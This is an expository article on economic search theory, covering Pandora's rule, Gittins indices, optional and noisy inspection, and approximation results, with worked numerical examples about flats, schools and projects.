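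Capped values also explain why a searcher may never inspect the second option. In the earlier example with uniform values, the first option's capped value is always between 0.7 and about 0.72, while the second's is never above 0.6. Even if the second option is worth 0.95, it counts as only 0.6, so the searcher takes the first. If she has only one option and always inspects it, its average capped value equals its mean less its fee, which is why her payoff in that example is 0.72.

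In another case from Armstrong that is easy to solve, shoppers choose between products whose values to them follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Each shopper's cost of inspecting each product is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The reservation values then also follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the capped values follow one with mean 1/2. With two products, the average shopper gains 0.75, half of what she would gain if inspection were free. She stops after one product if its value is at least the lower of the two reservation values. This happens with probability 2/3, so only a third of shoppers inspect the second product.

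### The Gittins index

Pandora's rule is a special case of John Gittins's solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after slot machines. A gambler has several machines and can play one at a time. Playing a machine pays something and may change what that machine will do next, but it does not affect the others. Gittins's solution is to give each machine a number based on that machine alone and always play the one with the highest number.

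The number, now called the Gittins index, is the sure payoff that would make the gambler indifferent between accepting it now and playing the machine at least once more, with the right to accept the payoff later. A closed box's index is its reservation value, and an open box's index is the value inside, since all that remains is to take it. Pandora's two-part rule then reduces to acting on the option with the highest index, by inspecting it if it is closed and taking it if it is open. The firm begins with indices of 140 for omega and 70 for alpha, so it develops omega. If omega saves 240, its index rises to 240 and the firm uses it. If omega saves nothing, its index falls to 0 and the firm develops alpha, then uses it.

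Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, mention a version of the problem described as golf with more than one ball. The player chooses which ball to hit next, pays for each stroke, and finishes as soon as any ball is in the hole. A searcher likewise pays to make progress with several options but finishes with only one.

The result depends on each option staying the same until the searcher acts on it, which fails if inspecting one option changes what she believes about another. It also depends on her having only one way to proceed with each option. If she can take an option without inspecting it, the index no longer guarantees the best order.

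### How far the rule extends

Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize" and described several cases where it fails. If the searcher can inspect only some of the options, she cannot use reservation values to choose which ones. For example, a firm with time for only one project should choose alpha, despite its lower reservation value. Once she has chosen which options to inspect, the rule gives the right order. The rule also works when inspection costs are uncertain, provided they are independent of everything else, because she can use their averages.

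Weitzman expected a binding time limit, like risk aversion, to favour safer options, and suggested using a higher interest rate as a rough allowance for it. A deadline on one option can reduce the payoff from following his order much more. If the firm had to develop alpha first or lose it, starting with omega would give it 28, while starting with alpha would give it 75. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* gives a two-option example in which a searcher who follows Weitzman's order gets an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible payoff. One option has a slightly higher reservation value because it costs little to open and occasionally contains a large prize. Weitzman's order therefore puts it first, ignoring how soon each option expires.

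Sometimes a searcher has to inspect one option before she can reach another. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) shows that reservation values can still give the best plan when each option has at most one other that must come before it, provided that the values account for the later options an inspection opens up. Suppose the firm already has a method that saves 80, and omega requires equipment that the firm would get only by developing alpha. Developing alpha alone would leave the firm with 75 on average, which is less than the 80 it already has. The chance to go on to omega raises that average to 85, so alpha becomes worth developing. Alpha's reservation value, the sure saving at which the firm would be indifferent between developing alpha and stopping, rises from 70 to about 88.

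*Optimal Search and Discovery* (Greminger, 2021) adds options that the searcher does not yet know exist, which Weitzman's model also omits. Suppose a person who wants a phone knows of one model and can either inspect it or pay to discover others. If her expectations about undiscovered phones do not change as she searches, discovery has its own reservation value, and she should always take the action with the highest reservation value. An index fixed in advance still determines which phone she buys.

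Weitzman also assumed that the searcher benefits only from the option she finally takes. He thought that a project with some benefit during the search might be worth inspecting first even if the searcher was unlikely to choose it. Olszewski and Weber study this kind of search, using the example of a student who tries several subjects before choosing a major and benefits from every course. They ask which ways of valuing all the discoveries together keep a version of Pandora's rule optimal.

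They assume that the order of discovery does not matter, that a better discovery never hurts, and that improving one discovery adds no more when the others are better. Under these conditions, the rule is optimal for every possible set of costs and odds only if the total benefit has the form

u(best value) + the sum of f(value) over all the other inspected options.

Here u is the benefit from the option the searcher takes, and f is the benefit from an option she inspects but does not take. Both must be zero for a worthless option, and u, f and u − f must never fall as values rise. Olszewski and Weber also prove the converse, that the rule is always optimal when the benefit has this form. They do this by turning the search into a bandit problem and using the Gittins index. Weitzman's problem is the case where u(x) = x and f(x) = 0.

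If the firm could recover a tenth of the savings from a technology it developed but did not use, alpha would bring in 7.75 on average even if omega succeeded. This is less than alpha's cost of 15, so the firm should still start with omega and stop if it works. If the firm could recover a fifth, alpha would bring in 15.5 on average, which is more than its cost, so the firm should develop alpha whether or not omega succeeds.

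The rule can also be optimal for particular costs and odds when the benefit does not have this form. Olszewski and Weber prove this for cases that meet a further condition on how the benefits combine and in which nothing the searcher finds can change the ranking of the remaining reservation values. They also give an example where all prizes are the same and each further prize adds less than the last. In that example, the searcher should start with the option with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of success, and stop when another prize would be worth no more than the next option's ratio. For the two methods of making a component, the ratios are 15 for the cheap one and 20 for the expensive one. If the cheap method works, the firm should stop if a working backup would be worth 18, but try the expensive method if it would be worth 25.

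## Choosing an option without inspecting it

Pandora's rule assumes that a searcher must inspect an option before taking it, but in many real choices she need not. Besides the student who can enrol at a school he has never visited, Doval mentions a firm that can start producing with a new technology before it knows the true cost, and an owner who can give an asset to one of several applicants without checking who would use it best. When inspection is optional, every uninspected option is also a fallback worth its average value. This gives the searcher more reasons to stop and may change which option she should inspect first.

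### The backup value and the three zones

Suppose one option remains. Its value X has mean μ, inspecting it costs c, and the best payoff the searcher could already take is y. She can keep y, take the option unseen and expect μ, or pay c and then take the better of the two. Inspecting beats keeping y when y is below the option's reservation value z, as before. It beats taking the option unseen if

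E[max(y − X, 0)] > c.

The left side is what she gains, on average, by discovering that the option is worse than y and turning it down. This gain rises with y, because the more she already has, the more she loses by ending up with a bad option. The backup value b is the y at which the gain equals the fee:

c = E[max(b − X, 0)].

For the renter's far flat at a fee of $40, this becomes 0.5 × (b − 300) = 40, so b is $380. Its reservation value is still $820. She can use these two numbers to decide what to do when only the far flat remains.

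| Best payoff she already has | Best choice |
|---|---|
| $380 or less | Sign for the far flat unseen |
| Between $380 and $820 | View the far flat and take the better |
| $820 or more | Keep what she has |

If the near flat is noisy, it is worth $400, which is just inside the middle zone, so she views the far flat. If the viewing cost $100, the middle zone would run only from $500 to $700. The noisy flat would then fall below it, and she would sign for the far flat without viewing it.

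In a 2014 draft of her paper, Doval explains the two cutoffs by the mistakes that an inspection prevents. A searcher who does not look keeps y if it is above μ and takes the option if y is below μ. In the first case she may reject an option that was better, and in the second she may accept one that was worse. Looking is most valuable when y equals μ, because neither choice is better without more information. As y moves away from μ in either direction, a surprise large enough to change her choice becomes less likely or less valuable.

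If an option is worth R with probability p and a lower amount L otherwise, its backup value is L + c/(1 − p), provided this is below R. If the option's value is uniform between 0 and 1, its backup value is √(2c). With a fee of c = 0.08, the middle zone for the uniform option runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

The backup value also has a counterpart to the capped value. Raising every value of X below b to b adds c on average, and lowering every value above z to z subtracts c, so the two changes together leave the mean at μ. The far flat's two values become $380 and $820, which still average $600. Doval therefore describes b as the lowest prize the searcher expects from an option she takes unseen, counting the fee she saves.

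### When she never inspects the second option

If the searcher inspects option 1 first, she inspects option 2 only if the better of X₁ and her fallback lies between b₂ and z₂. Under mandatory inspection, only a good first result could stop her, but here a bad one can too, because option 2 then looks clearly better and she can take it without inspecting it.

Two options have values uniform between 0 and 1, and each has an inspection fee of 0.08. If the searcher must inspect an option before choosing it, she inspects the second whenever the first is worth less than 0.6, which happens 60 per cent of the time. When inspection is optional, she inspects the second only if the first is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens 20 per cent of the time. If the first is worth less than 0.4, she takes the second without inspecting it. Her average payoff rises from 0.528 to about 0.549.

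The searcher never inspects the second option if every possible first result falls outside the middle zone. At a fee of $100, the renter never views the far flat because a quiet near flat is well above the zone from $500 to $700 and a noisy one is well below it. When inspection was mandatory, a searcher without a high fallback stopped every time only if X₁ was at least z₂ in every case. When inspection is optional, X₁ can also fall below the zone.

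A high enough fee also rules out the second inspection by closing the middle zone altogether. Since a look is most valuable when y equals μ, no value of y can justify it if

c ≥ E[max(μ − X, 0)].

The right side is half the average distance between the option's value and its mean. It is $150 for either of the renter's flats and 0.125 for the uniform option. This limit doesn't apply when inspection is mandatory, since a searcher with no other option would pay any fee up to the option's average value.

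Doval proves that the limit still applies when other options are available. If an option's fee is at or above the limit, some optimal plan never inspects that option, so the searcher can treat it as a known payoff of μ. If the far flat cost $150 or more to view, the renter could treat it as a fallback worth $600.

The same reasoning changes the answer in the earlier example, where the searcher paid 0.08 to open an option worth between 0.7 and 0.9 and always stopped there, for a payoff of 0.72. The limit for that option is only 0.025, so if she can take it unseen, she should do so immediately. Her expected payoff is then 0.8, and she inspects neither option.

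### The two schools

The two schools described earlier show how optional inspection can change the order of visits. The safer school is worth 1, 2 or 5 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The riskier one is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, and each visit costs 0.25. The safer school has both the higher reservation value (4 against 2.5) and the higher backup value (2 against 0.5), yet the student should visit the riskier one first.

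If he does, half the time he finds that it is worth 3. That lies between 2 and 4, so he visits the safer school as well and expects 3.25 after paying for the second visit. The other half of the time the riskier school is worth 0, and he enrols at the safer school unseen, which is worth 2.5 on average. His expected payoff is

−0.25 + 0.5 × 3.25 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.625.

If he visits the safer school first, he stops if it is worth 5. If it is worth 2 or 1, he goes on to the riskier school and expects 2.25 or 1.75, since both values fall in that school's middle zone. His expected payoff is

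−0.25 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 1.75 = 2.5625.

| Plan | If he must visit before enrolling | If he may enrol unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the riskier school first | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| Visit the safer school first | 2.5625 | 2.5625 |
| Enrol at the safer school unseen | Not allowed | 2.5 |

The student ends up at the better school whichever one he visits first, so the two orders differ only in the number of visits. Starting with the safer school takes 1.75 visits on average. Starting with the riskier school takes two visits if he must see a school before enrolling, but an average of only 1.5 if he can enroll without a visit. Optional inspection therefore makes it better to start with the riskier school, which reverses Pandora's order.

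This example is unusually simple because, if the riskier school is worth 0, the safer school is certain to be better. In another of Doval's examples, the searcher takes the unseen option even though it might be worse than what she has. Option A is worth 0, 1 or 5 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Option B is worth 0, 0.5 or 4.3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.55 and 0.25. Each costs 0.1 to inspect, and A has the higher reservation value (4 against 3.9) and the higher backup value (1 against 0.5).

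Starting with B gives 1.95 on average, compared with 1.915 for starting with A. If B is worth 4.3, the searcher keeps it. If B is worth 0.5 or nothing, she takes A unseen. She might give up a sure 0.5 for an option worth 0, but this happens too rarely to justify the fee for inspecting A.

### Which of two options to inspect first

With two options, the searcher can solve the whole problem by comparing a few payoffs, as Doval's 2014 draft shows. Let option 1 have the higher reservation value, and let y be the fallback. If y is at least as high as both backup values, being able to take an option unseen has no value, and Pandora's rule applies. If y is lower but option 1 has the lower backup value, the searcher should start by inspecting option 1, because it is better to inspect than option 2 and worse to take unseen.

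The difficult case is the one the student faces, where option 1 has the higher value on both measures and y is below b₁. Option 1 is then the better one to inspect and also the better one to keep in reserve, and the searcher cannot use it for both. Once she has inspected it, she has paid the fee that she might have saved. The expected payoff from starting with option 1, minus the expected payoff from starting with option 2, is

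E[max(min(X₁, X₂, z₁) − z₂, 0)] − E[max(b₁ − max(X₁, X₂, b₂, y), 0)].

The first term measures the advantage of starting with option 1 when both options turn out to be good. The second measures the disadvantage of starting with it when both turn out to be bad and she would have done better to keep option 1 as a fallback.

For the schools, the first term is positive only when the safer school is worth 5 and the riskier one 3. This happens one time in eight and contributes (3 − 2.5)/8 = 0.0625. The second term is positive only when the safer school is worth 1 and the riskier one 0, which also happens one time in eight and contributes (2 − 1)/8 = 0.125. The difference is −0.0625, which matches the table.

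A better fallback weakens the case for keeping the safer school in reserve. If the student could get 1.5 without attending either school, the two terms would be equal and he could visit either one first. With a fallback between 1.5 and 4, he should visit the safer school first, as he would under Pandora's rule.

When inspection is optional, it can be best to inspect the worse option first. Suppose each of two options costs 1 to inspect and is worth 10, 2 or 0. The probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for option 1, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for option 2. If the searcher had to inspect an option before taking it, she should start with option 1. Doval shows that when inspection is optional, she should start with option 2. This gives her 7.7 on average after inspection costs, compared with 7.62 for starting with option 1 and 7.4 for taking option 1 without inspecting it. She keeps option 2 if it is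 worth 10, and otherwise takes option 1 without inspecting it.

### Taking an option unseen at the start

A searcher may also do best to inspect nothing. Doval gives two conditions that must hold if she is to take an option unseen while others remain closed:

- its mean is at least as high as every other option's reservation value;
- its backup value is at least as high as every other option's mean, and as the best payoff she already has.

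If the first condition fails, she can do better by inspecting another option and taking the chosen one unseen if the result is poor. If the second fails, she should inspect the chosen option itself, because she has a good enough alternative if it turns out to be poor. Together the conditions imply that the chosen option has the highest mean, the highest reservation value and the highest backup value of all the uninspected options.

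Whether the conditions hold for the renter depends on the viewing fees. If viewing costs $30 for the near flat and $40 for the far flat, the far flat's reservation value is $820, above the near flat's mean of $700, so the first condition fails. If the far flat's fee rises to $100, its reservation value falls to $700 and the first condition just holds. The second still fails, because the near flat's backup value is $460, below the far flat's mean of $600. If each viewing costs $120, the far flat's reservation value is $660 and the near flat's backup value is $640, so both conditions hold. She should then sign for the near flat unseen, because viewing either flat first would give her only $680 on average.

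Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that taking an option unseen is best. The safer school meets them, since its mean of 2.5 equals the riskier school's reservation value and its backup value of 2 exceeds the riskier school's mean of 1.5. But enrolling there unseen gives the student 2.5, when he could have 2.625. If the safer school were the only one on offer, he should enrol without a visit. Adding the riskier school makes it worthwhile to visit that school, even though it is worse both to visit and to take unseen.

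A stricter test does settle whether to take an option unseen. The searcher should do so if the option's backup value is at least as high as both the other option's reservation value and her fallback. After fees, the other option can never be worth more than its reservation value, and the option she takes unseen is effectively never worth less than its backup value. If each of the renter's viewings cost $130, the near flat's backup value would be $660 and the far flat's reservation value $640, so she could take the near flat unseen without comparing any plans.

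### When Pandora's order survives

Doval's main theorem gives a sufficient condition for Pandora's order to be optimal for the whole set of options. The condition is tested on each pair, as if those were the only two options and there were no fallback. Starting with the option that has the higher reservation value must always be at least as good as starting with the other, and at least as good as taking it unseen. The stopping rule then changes only for the last option, where the three zones apply.

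One such case arises when the option with the higher reservation value has the lower backup value, so that its middle zone contains the other option's. This happens, for example, when two options have the same fee and one is a mean-preserving spread of the other. The riskier option is more attractive to inspect, as it is when inspection is mandatory, but less attractive to take unseen because it may contain worse prizes.

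Suppose a risky option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and a safer one is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7. Each costs 0.5 to inspect. Inspecting the risky option is worthwhile when the searcher's fallback is worth between 1 and 9, and inspecting the safer one is worthwhile when the fallback is worth between 4 and 6. She should inspect the risky option first, keep it if it is worth 10, and otherwise take the safer one without inspecting it. Her expected payoff is then 7 after inspection costs, compared with 6.5 if she starts with the safer option.

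Peter Postl discussed this case for two options with equal fees in an unpublished 2004 paper on delegated search, in which one person searches on behalf of another. Doval took her two schools from one of his examples and extended his result to any number of options and to unequal fees.

Pandora's order is also optimal when the options have equal fees and differ only in their means, with values spread symmetrically around each mean. With two such options and a low fallback, the advantage of inspecting the better one first exactly cancels the advantage of keeping it in reserve, so either order is optimal. The renter's flats meet these conditions if their viewing fees are equal, since each flat is worth either $300 more or $300 less than its mean. At $30 a viewing, she expects $780 whichever flat she sees first, and at $60 she expects $740. If the fee is above $100, she should sign for the near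 flat unseen.

Inspecting options in order of reservation value can fail when each option holds either a prize or the same low value and the inspection fees are equal. With two such options, a searcher who inspects anything should start with the one with the larger prize, even if the other has the higher reservation value. Suppose option 1 is worth 10 with probability 0.8, option 2 is worth 12 with probability 0.3, both are otherwise worthless, and each costs 1 to inspect. Option 1 has the higher reservation value, 8.75 against about 8.67. But starting with option 2 gives 8.2 on average, compared with 7.72 for starting with option 1 and 8 for taking option 1 unseen.

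Doval calls options like this second one "stretch" boxes, a term she takes from work on college applications. If the long shot succeeds, the searcher has the larger prize, and if it fails, she takes the likelier option without inspecting it. The searcher makes only one inspection in either order, but if she started with the likelier option, she would miss the larger prize whenever both options were good.

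### Why no single ranking works

With mandatory inspection, the searcher can give each option one number and act on the highest. No such ranking works when inspection is optional, even with a single closed option. Whether it is better to inspect the option or take it unseen depends on what else the searcher has, but an index would have to score the two actions separately without that information. For example, with $300 in hand the renter should sign for the far flat unseen, but with $500 in hand she should view it.

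Giving each option two numbers does not solve the problem either. In the example where each option is worth 10, 2 or 0, option 2 has a reservation value of 8 and a backup value of 2.8, and the searcher should inspect it first. Doval replaces option 2 with one that has the same reservation and backup values but is worth 9 with probability 14/19 and nothing otherwise. The fee is also 14/19. (Her paper prints it as 14/9, apparently a misprint, since only 14/19 gives these values.) The searcher should now start with option 1, which gives about 7.99, compared with 7.84 for starting with option 2.

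With three options, the best order can depend on what the searcher finds. Suppose the student also has an offer from the long-shot school, which is worth 10, 1.5 or nothing. He should visit it first. If it is worth 10, he stops. If it is worth nothing, he is back to the original two schools and should visit the riskier one next. If it is worth 1.5, Doval has him visit the safer one next, though the two orders are equally good. If the middle value were 1.8 instead, visiting the safer school next would be strictly better.

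Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection: Optimal Structure and a PTAS*, prove that some optimal plan uses at most two inspection orders, both fixed in advance, and switches between them at most once. The searcher starts with one order, in which the last option is the only one she might take unseen. If she finds a value above a certain threshold, she rules out taking anything unseen and follows Pandora's rule for the rest of the search. If she never finds one, she takes the last option without inspecting it.

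For the student's original two schools, the threshold is a fallback worth 1.5. Any smaller fallback leaves his best plan and his expected payoff of 2.625 unchanged, because he never uses it. If the fallback is worth more than 1.5, he never enrols at a school without visiting it. When the long shot is included, his initial order is long shot, riskier school, safer school, and the safer school is the one he might choose without a visit.

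### Many options and approximate plans

Even with this structure, the searcher has to find the right initial order. Fu, Li and Liu (2022) prove in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that this is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Their proof uses options worth only 0, ½ or 1. It shows that a method that always finds the best order could also solve a known hard problem, dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

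The link relies on one option with a high reservation value and a high fee. It is the best option to leave closed while the searcher finds only zeros, but the first she should inspect once she finds ½. Another option's position in the order then divides the rest into two groups, and the best plan makes those groups as equal as possible. The problem becomes easy again if every option is worth 0 or 1. It is also easy with only two options, because the searcher has at most a handful of payoffs to compare.

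A searcher with many options can still get close to the best payoff. Beyhaghi and Cai give a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), as do Fu and colleagues. For any chosen shortfall, such as 1 per cent, the scheme finds a plan that comes within that shortfall of the best payoff. For a fixed shortfall, the computing time grows only as a power of the number of options.

Beyhaghi and Kleinberg point out that the better of two much simpler plans always gets at least half the best possible payoff. The searcher can either follow Pandora's rule as if inspection were mandatory or take the option with the highest mean without inspecting it. The best plan's payoff comes partly from options it inspects and partly from options it takes without inspection. Pandora's rule earns at least as much as the first part, and the highest mean is at least as much as the second, so the larger of the two is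 at least half the total.

They improve on this with committing policies, in which the searcher decides before starting which options she will never inspect and which she will never take without inspecting. She needs to consider at most one option of the first kind, since she would only take the one with the highest mean. With two options, this leaves three plans to compare. For the schools, the best of the three is never to take either school without visiting it, which gives 2.5625, about 98 per cent of the best possible payoff. It falls short because, under his best plan, the student sometimes visits the safer school and sometimes takes it unseen, which a committing policy doesn't allow.

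Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best committing policy always achieves at least four fifths of the best payoff with two options, and that no higher guarantee is possible. For more options, they proved a guarantee of about 63 per cent and thought that four fifths might hold there too. Guha and colleagues had already proved the four-fifths guarantee in 2008 for options with finitely many possible values. They studied wireless channels, which a device can test before transmitting or use untested. Beyhaghi and Cai later extended the result to all distributions.

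In more recent work, the searcher makes a separate commitment for each option. Scully and Doval (2024), in *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, consider a buyer who must pay an unknown price for one of several items and wants to keep her total cost low. For each item, she calculates its reservation price and a probability that depends only on that item's odds and fee. She uses this probability to choose at random between making inspection mandatory for the item and never inspecting it, then follows Pandora's rule. Her expected cost is at most a third above the minimum. Randomising is never better than the best fixed commitment, but she doesn't have to compare all the possible commitments, whose number grows very quickly when she has to buy several items.

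Chawla, Christou and colleagues (2024), in *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information*, study a searcher who wants to maximise value and may choose several options, for example any three. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg's 63 per cent guarantee also applies to this problem, but finding the right commitment could require checking an enormous number of possible commitments. Chawla and colleagues give a commitment that can be computed efficiently and achieves at least 58 per cent of the best payoff. Their method also covers options that the searcher can partly inspect.

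Making inspection optional also limits what an inspector can charge. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (Chawla, Christou and colleagues, 2026) studies a home inspector who sets a fee for reporting on each house a buyer is considering. In the opening example, two houses are each worth either 3 or 1. The better house is worth 3 with probability 0.8, and the other with probability 0.2. If the buyer must have a report before she can buy, the inspector can charge 2.6 for the report on the better house, which is the house's entire average value. She pays this because the report gives her the right to buy.

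If the buyer can buy a house unseen, she can get 2.6 on average without paying the inspector. Full knowledge of both houses would raise this to 2.68, so the inspector can earn at most 0.08, and he can do so by charging that much for the report on the better house. If that house turns out to be worth 1, the buyer takes the other one unseen, since it is worth at least as much, and she would not pay for a second report.

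## Inspections that reveal only part of the truth

Weitzman assumed that inspecting an option removes all uncertainty about it, but few real inspections do. A renter who views a flat on a Sunday learns little about weekday traffic, and an interview gives an employer only a rough idea of how well a candidate will work. Suppose again that a searcher must inspect an option before taking it, and that she gets only one look at each, which may mislead her. Whether she ever inspects the second option then depends on the odds, the fees and how much each look reveals.

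### What an unclear result is worth

The far flat is worth $900 to the renter if it is quiet and $300 if it is noisy, with equal probability. On a Sunday, a quiet flat always seems quiet, but a noisy one also seems quiet half the time. The flat therefore has a 3/4 chance of seeming quiet. If it does, there is a 2/3 chance that it is quiet, so it is worth $700 on average. If it seems noisy, it is certainly noisy and worth $300. The $700 and $300 are the posterior means, the expected values of the flat once she knows the result of the viewing.

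She is risk neutral and can't learn anything more about the flat before choosing, so a flat with a posterior mean of $700 is worth as much to her as a sure $700. The problem is therefore the same as Weitzman's, with each option's value X replaced by its posterior mean Y. Pandora's rule still applies, and the second option's reservation value now solves

c₂ = E[max(Y₂ − z₂, 0)].

For the Sunday viewing, 0.75 × (700 − z₂) = 40, so z₂ is about $647. If the viewing always revealed the truth, z₂ would be $820.

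Two inspections with the same fee and the same distribution of posterior means lead to the same decisions, even if they work differently. Some information has no effect on decisions. Suppose an option is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 2, and an inspection shows only whether it is worth 1. The posterior mean is 1 whatever the result, so the searcher behaves as if she had learned nothing.

Posterior means are enough only because the inspection itself produces the unclear result. *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies advertisements that reach a shopper before she decides whether to inspect a product fully. Suppose an advertisement leaves her expecting a product to be worth 0.5, and inspecting it costs 0.1. If she is sure it is worth 0.5, its reservation value is 0.4. If she thinks it equally likely to be worth 0 or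 1, its reservation value is 0.8. She would therefore act differently in the two cases, even though the mean is the same.

### Garbling

Garbling an inspection means randomly altering its result without using any other information about the option's value. The Sunday viewing is a garbling of a weekday viewing that always reveals whether the flat is noisy. It gives the renter the same information as a friend who views the flat on a weekday and, whenever it is noisy, tosses a coin to decide whether to say it is quiet.

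Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, followed earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman in defining one experiment as at least as informative as another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can achieve any expected losses she could achieve with the second. He proved that an experiment is always at least as informative as a garbling of it. Conversely, if one experiment is at least as informative as another, the second must be a garbling of the first. This direction is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it for two possible states of the world, and Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

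Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of inspections unranked. Suppose an option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The first inspection identifies a third of the good options and never mistakes a bad one for a good one, so its posterior mean is 1 with probability 1/6 and 0.4 with probability 5/6. The second identifies a third of the bad options and never mistakes a good one for a bad one, so its posterior mean is 0 with probability 1/6 and 0.6 with probability 5/6. For a searcher who already has an option worth 0.7, the first inspection is worth 0.05 before its fee and the second is worth nothing. For a searcher whose existing option is worth 0.3, the first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.25. Since each inspection is better for one of these searchers, neither is a garbling of the other.

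When an option has only two possible values, Blackwell's results imply that one inspection is at least as informative as another exactly when its expected gain, E[max(Y − y, 0)], is at least as high for every payoff y that the searcher might already have.

### A less informative second inspection

Garbling the second option's inspection cannot raise its reservation value. Let Y₂ be the posterior mean after the clear inspection and Y₂′ the posterior mean after the garbled one. Blackwell's proof rests on the fact that Y₂′ is the average of Y₂ given the garbled result. In the Sunday example, Y₂′ is $700 when Y₂ is $900 with probability 2/3 and $300 with probability 1/3.

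Suppose the searcher has y and has seen the garbled result. If she had to choose now, her gain from the second option would be max(Y₂′ − y, 0). If she could also see the clear result, she could expect at least as much, because she would be free to ignore it. Averaging over all the garbled results gives

E[max(Y₂ − y, 0)] ≥ E[max(Y₂′ − y, 0)].

Let y equal z₂, the reservation value under the clear inspection. The left side is then c₂, so the garbled inspection's expected gain at z₂ is at most its fee. That gain falls as y rises, so the garbled inspection's reservation value, the payoff at which the gain equals the fee, cannot be above z₂. A garbling reverses a mean-preserving spread, so the reservation value falls only if the garbling mixes results from both sides of z₂.

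So if the searcher starts with option 1 and the inspection of option 1 stays the same, garbling the second inspection never makes her more likely to pay for it, apart from ties. Suppose the renter's present room is worth $700 and the near flat turns out to be noisy. If she can judge the far flat accurately, she inspects it, because its reservation value of $820 is above $700. If she can view it only on a Sunday, its reservation value is $647, which is below $700, so she does not inspect it.

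Even if the viewing reveals nothing, the far flat's reservation value is at least its mean minus the fee, which is $560. So if the renter's present room is worth only $200, as in the original example, she views the far flat whenever the near one proves noisy.

### A less informative first inspection

Garbling the first option's inspection lowers that option's reservation value or leaves it unchanged, so the option may no longer be inspected first. If it is still inspected first, garbling can also raise or lower the probability that the result is good enough for the decision-maker to stop.

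The renter's near flat, worth $1,000 if quiet and $400 if noisy, shows both effects. She can always judge the far flat accurately, so its reservation value is still $820. Her present room is again worth $200.

| How the near flat's viewing can mislead | Near flat's reservation value | Views first | Chance of viewing the far flat | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $940 | Near flat | 0.5 | $775 |
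| A noisy flat seems quiet one time in five | $850 | Near flat | 0.4 | $754 |
| A quiet flat seems noisy one time in five | $925 | Near flat | 0.6 | $766 |
| A noisy flat seems quiet half the time | $760 | Far flat | 1 | $745 |

In the second row, the near flat seems quiet 60 per cent of the time. When it does, it is worth $900 on average, which is still above $820, so she stops there more often than before. In the third row, it seems quiet only 40 per cent of the time, so she goes on to the far flat more often. In the last row, a flat that seems quiet is worth only $800 on average. The near flat's reservation value drops below $820, so she always inspects the far flat first.

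The searcher's payoff falls in all three cases. Noise can't raise it, because a searcher with a clear inspection could add the noise herself and then act as she would have with the noisy one.

### Two options worth 0 or 1

A symmetrical example separates the effect of information from differences between the options. Two options are each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and each costs 0.1 to inspect. With full information, both have a reservation value of 0.8. The searcher stops if the first is worth 1 and otherwise inspects the second, so she inspects the second half the time. Her payoff is

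−0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.6.

If inspections reveal nothing, every option she opens is worth 0.5 to her, and the other option's reservation value is 0.4, so she stops without inspecting the second option and gets 0.4.

Now suppose that each inspection identifies a third of the good options, as in the earlier comparison, so that the posterior mean is 1 with probability 1/6 and 0.4 with probability 5/6. The reservation value is again 0.4, because a one-in-six chance of gaining 0.6 is worth exactly the fee. If the first result is 0.4, she is indifferent between stopping and inspecting the second option, so the chance of a second inspection can be anything from 0 to 5/6, depending on how often she continues. Her payoff is 0.4 whatever she does. If she always continues after a poor result, the option she takes is worth 0.583 on average instead of 0.5, but she spends all of the difference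 on extra fees.

The table shows what happens as each inspection identifies fewer of the good options. Each row is a garbling of the one above.

| Share of good options that an inspection identifies | Reservation value | Chance of a second inspection | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| One third | 0.4 | 0 to 5/6 | 0.4 |
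| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

As inspections identify a smaller share of the good options, the searcher inspects the second option more often, until the share falls to one third. Below one third, she never inspects it. At 34 per cent, she strictly prefers to continue after a poor result, and she inspects the second option 83 per cent of the time. At 32 per cent, the first option is still worth about 0.405 to her after a poor result, slightly more than the reservation value of 0.4, so she always stops.

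If the garbling hides bad options instead, less information always means less search. An inspection that identifies only half of the bad options gives a posterior mean of 0 a quarter of the time and about 0.67 otherwise. The decision-maker stops at 0.67 and continues after 0, so she inspects the second option a quarter of the time and gets 0.5 on average. She searches less because she sometimes stops at a bad option that the inspection failed to identify, whereas noise that hides good options withholds results that would have let her stop.

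### Noise when values vary continuously

Zhou (2020), in *Improved Information in Search Markets*, studies how better information affects the length of a search among many similar sellers. After one visit, his shopper is as likely to continue as a searcher who has inspected one of two identical options. In one case, an inspection shows the true value with probability α and otherwise an unrelated value drawn from the same distribution, and the shopper cannot tell which she has seen. Her posterior mean for the seller's value is then α times the observed value plus 1 − α times the average value.

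This kind of noise always reduces search. It multiplies every possible gain by α, so it affects the decision to continue just as dividing the fee by α would. For values uniform between 0 and 1 and a fee of 0.08, the searcher inspects the second option 60 per cent of the time if inspections are exact. If they are right only half the time, she behaves as if the fee were 0.16 and inspects the second option about 43 per cent of the time. When α is 0.16 or less, she never inspects it.

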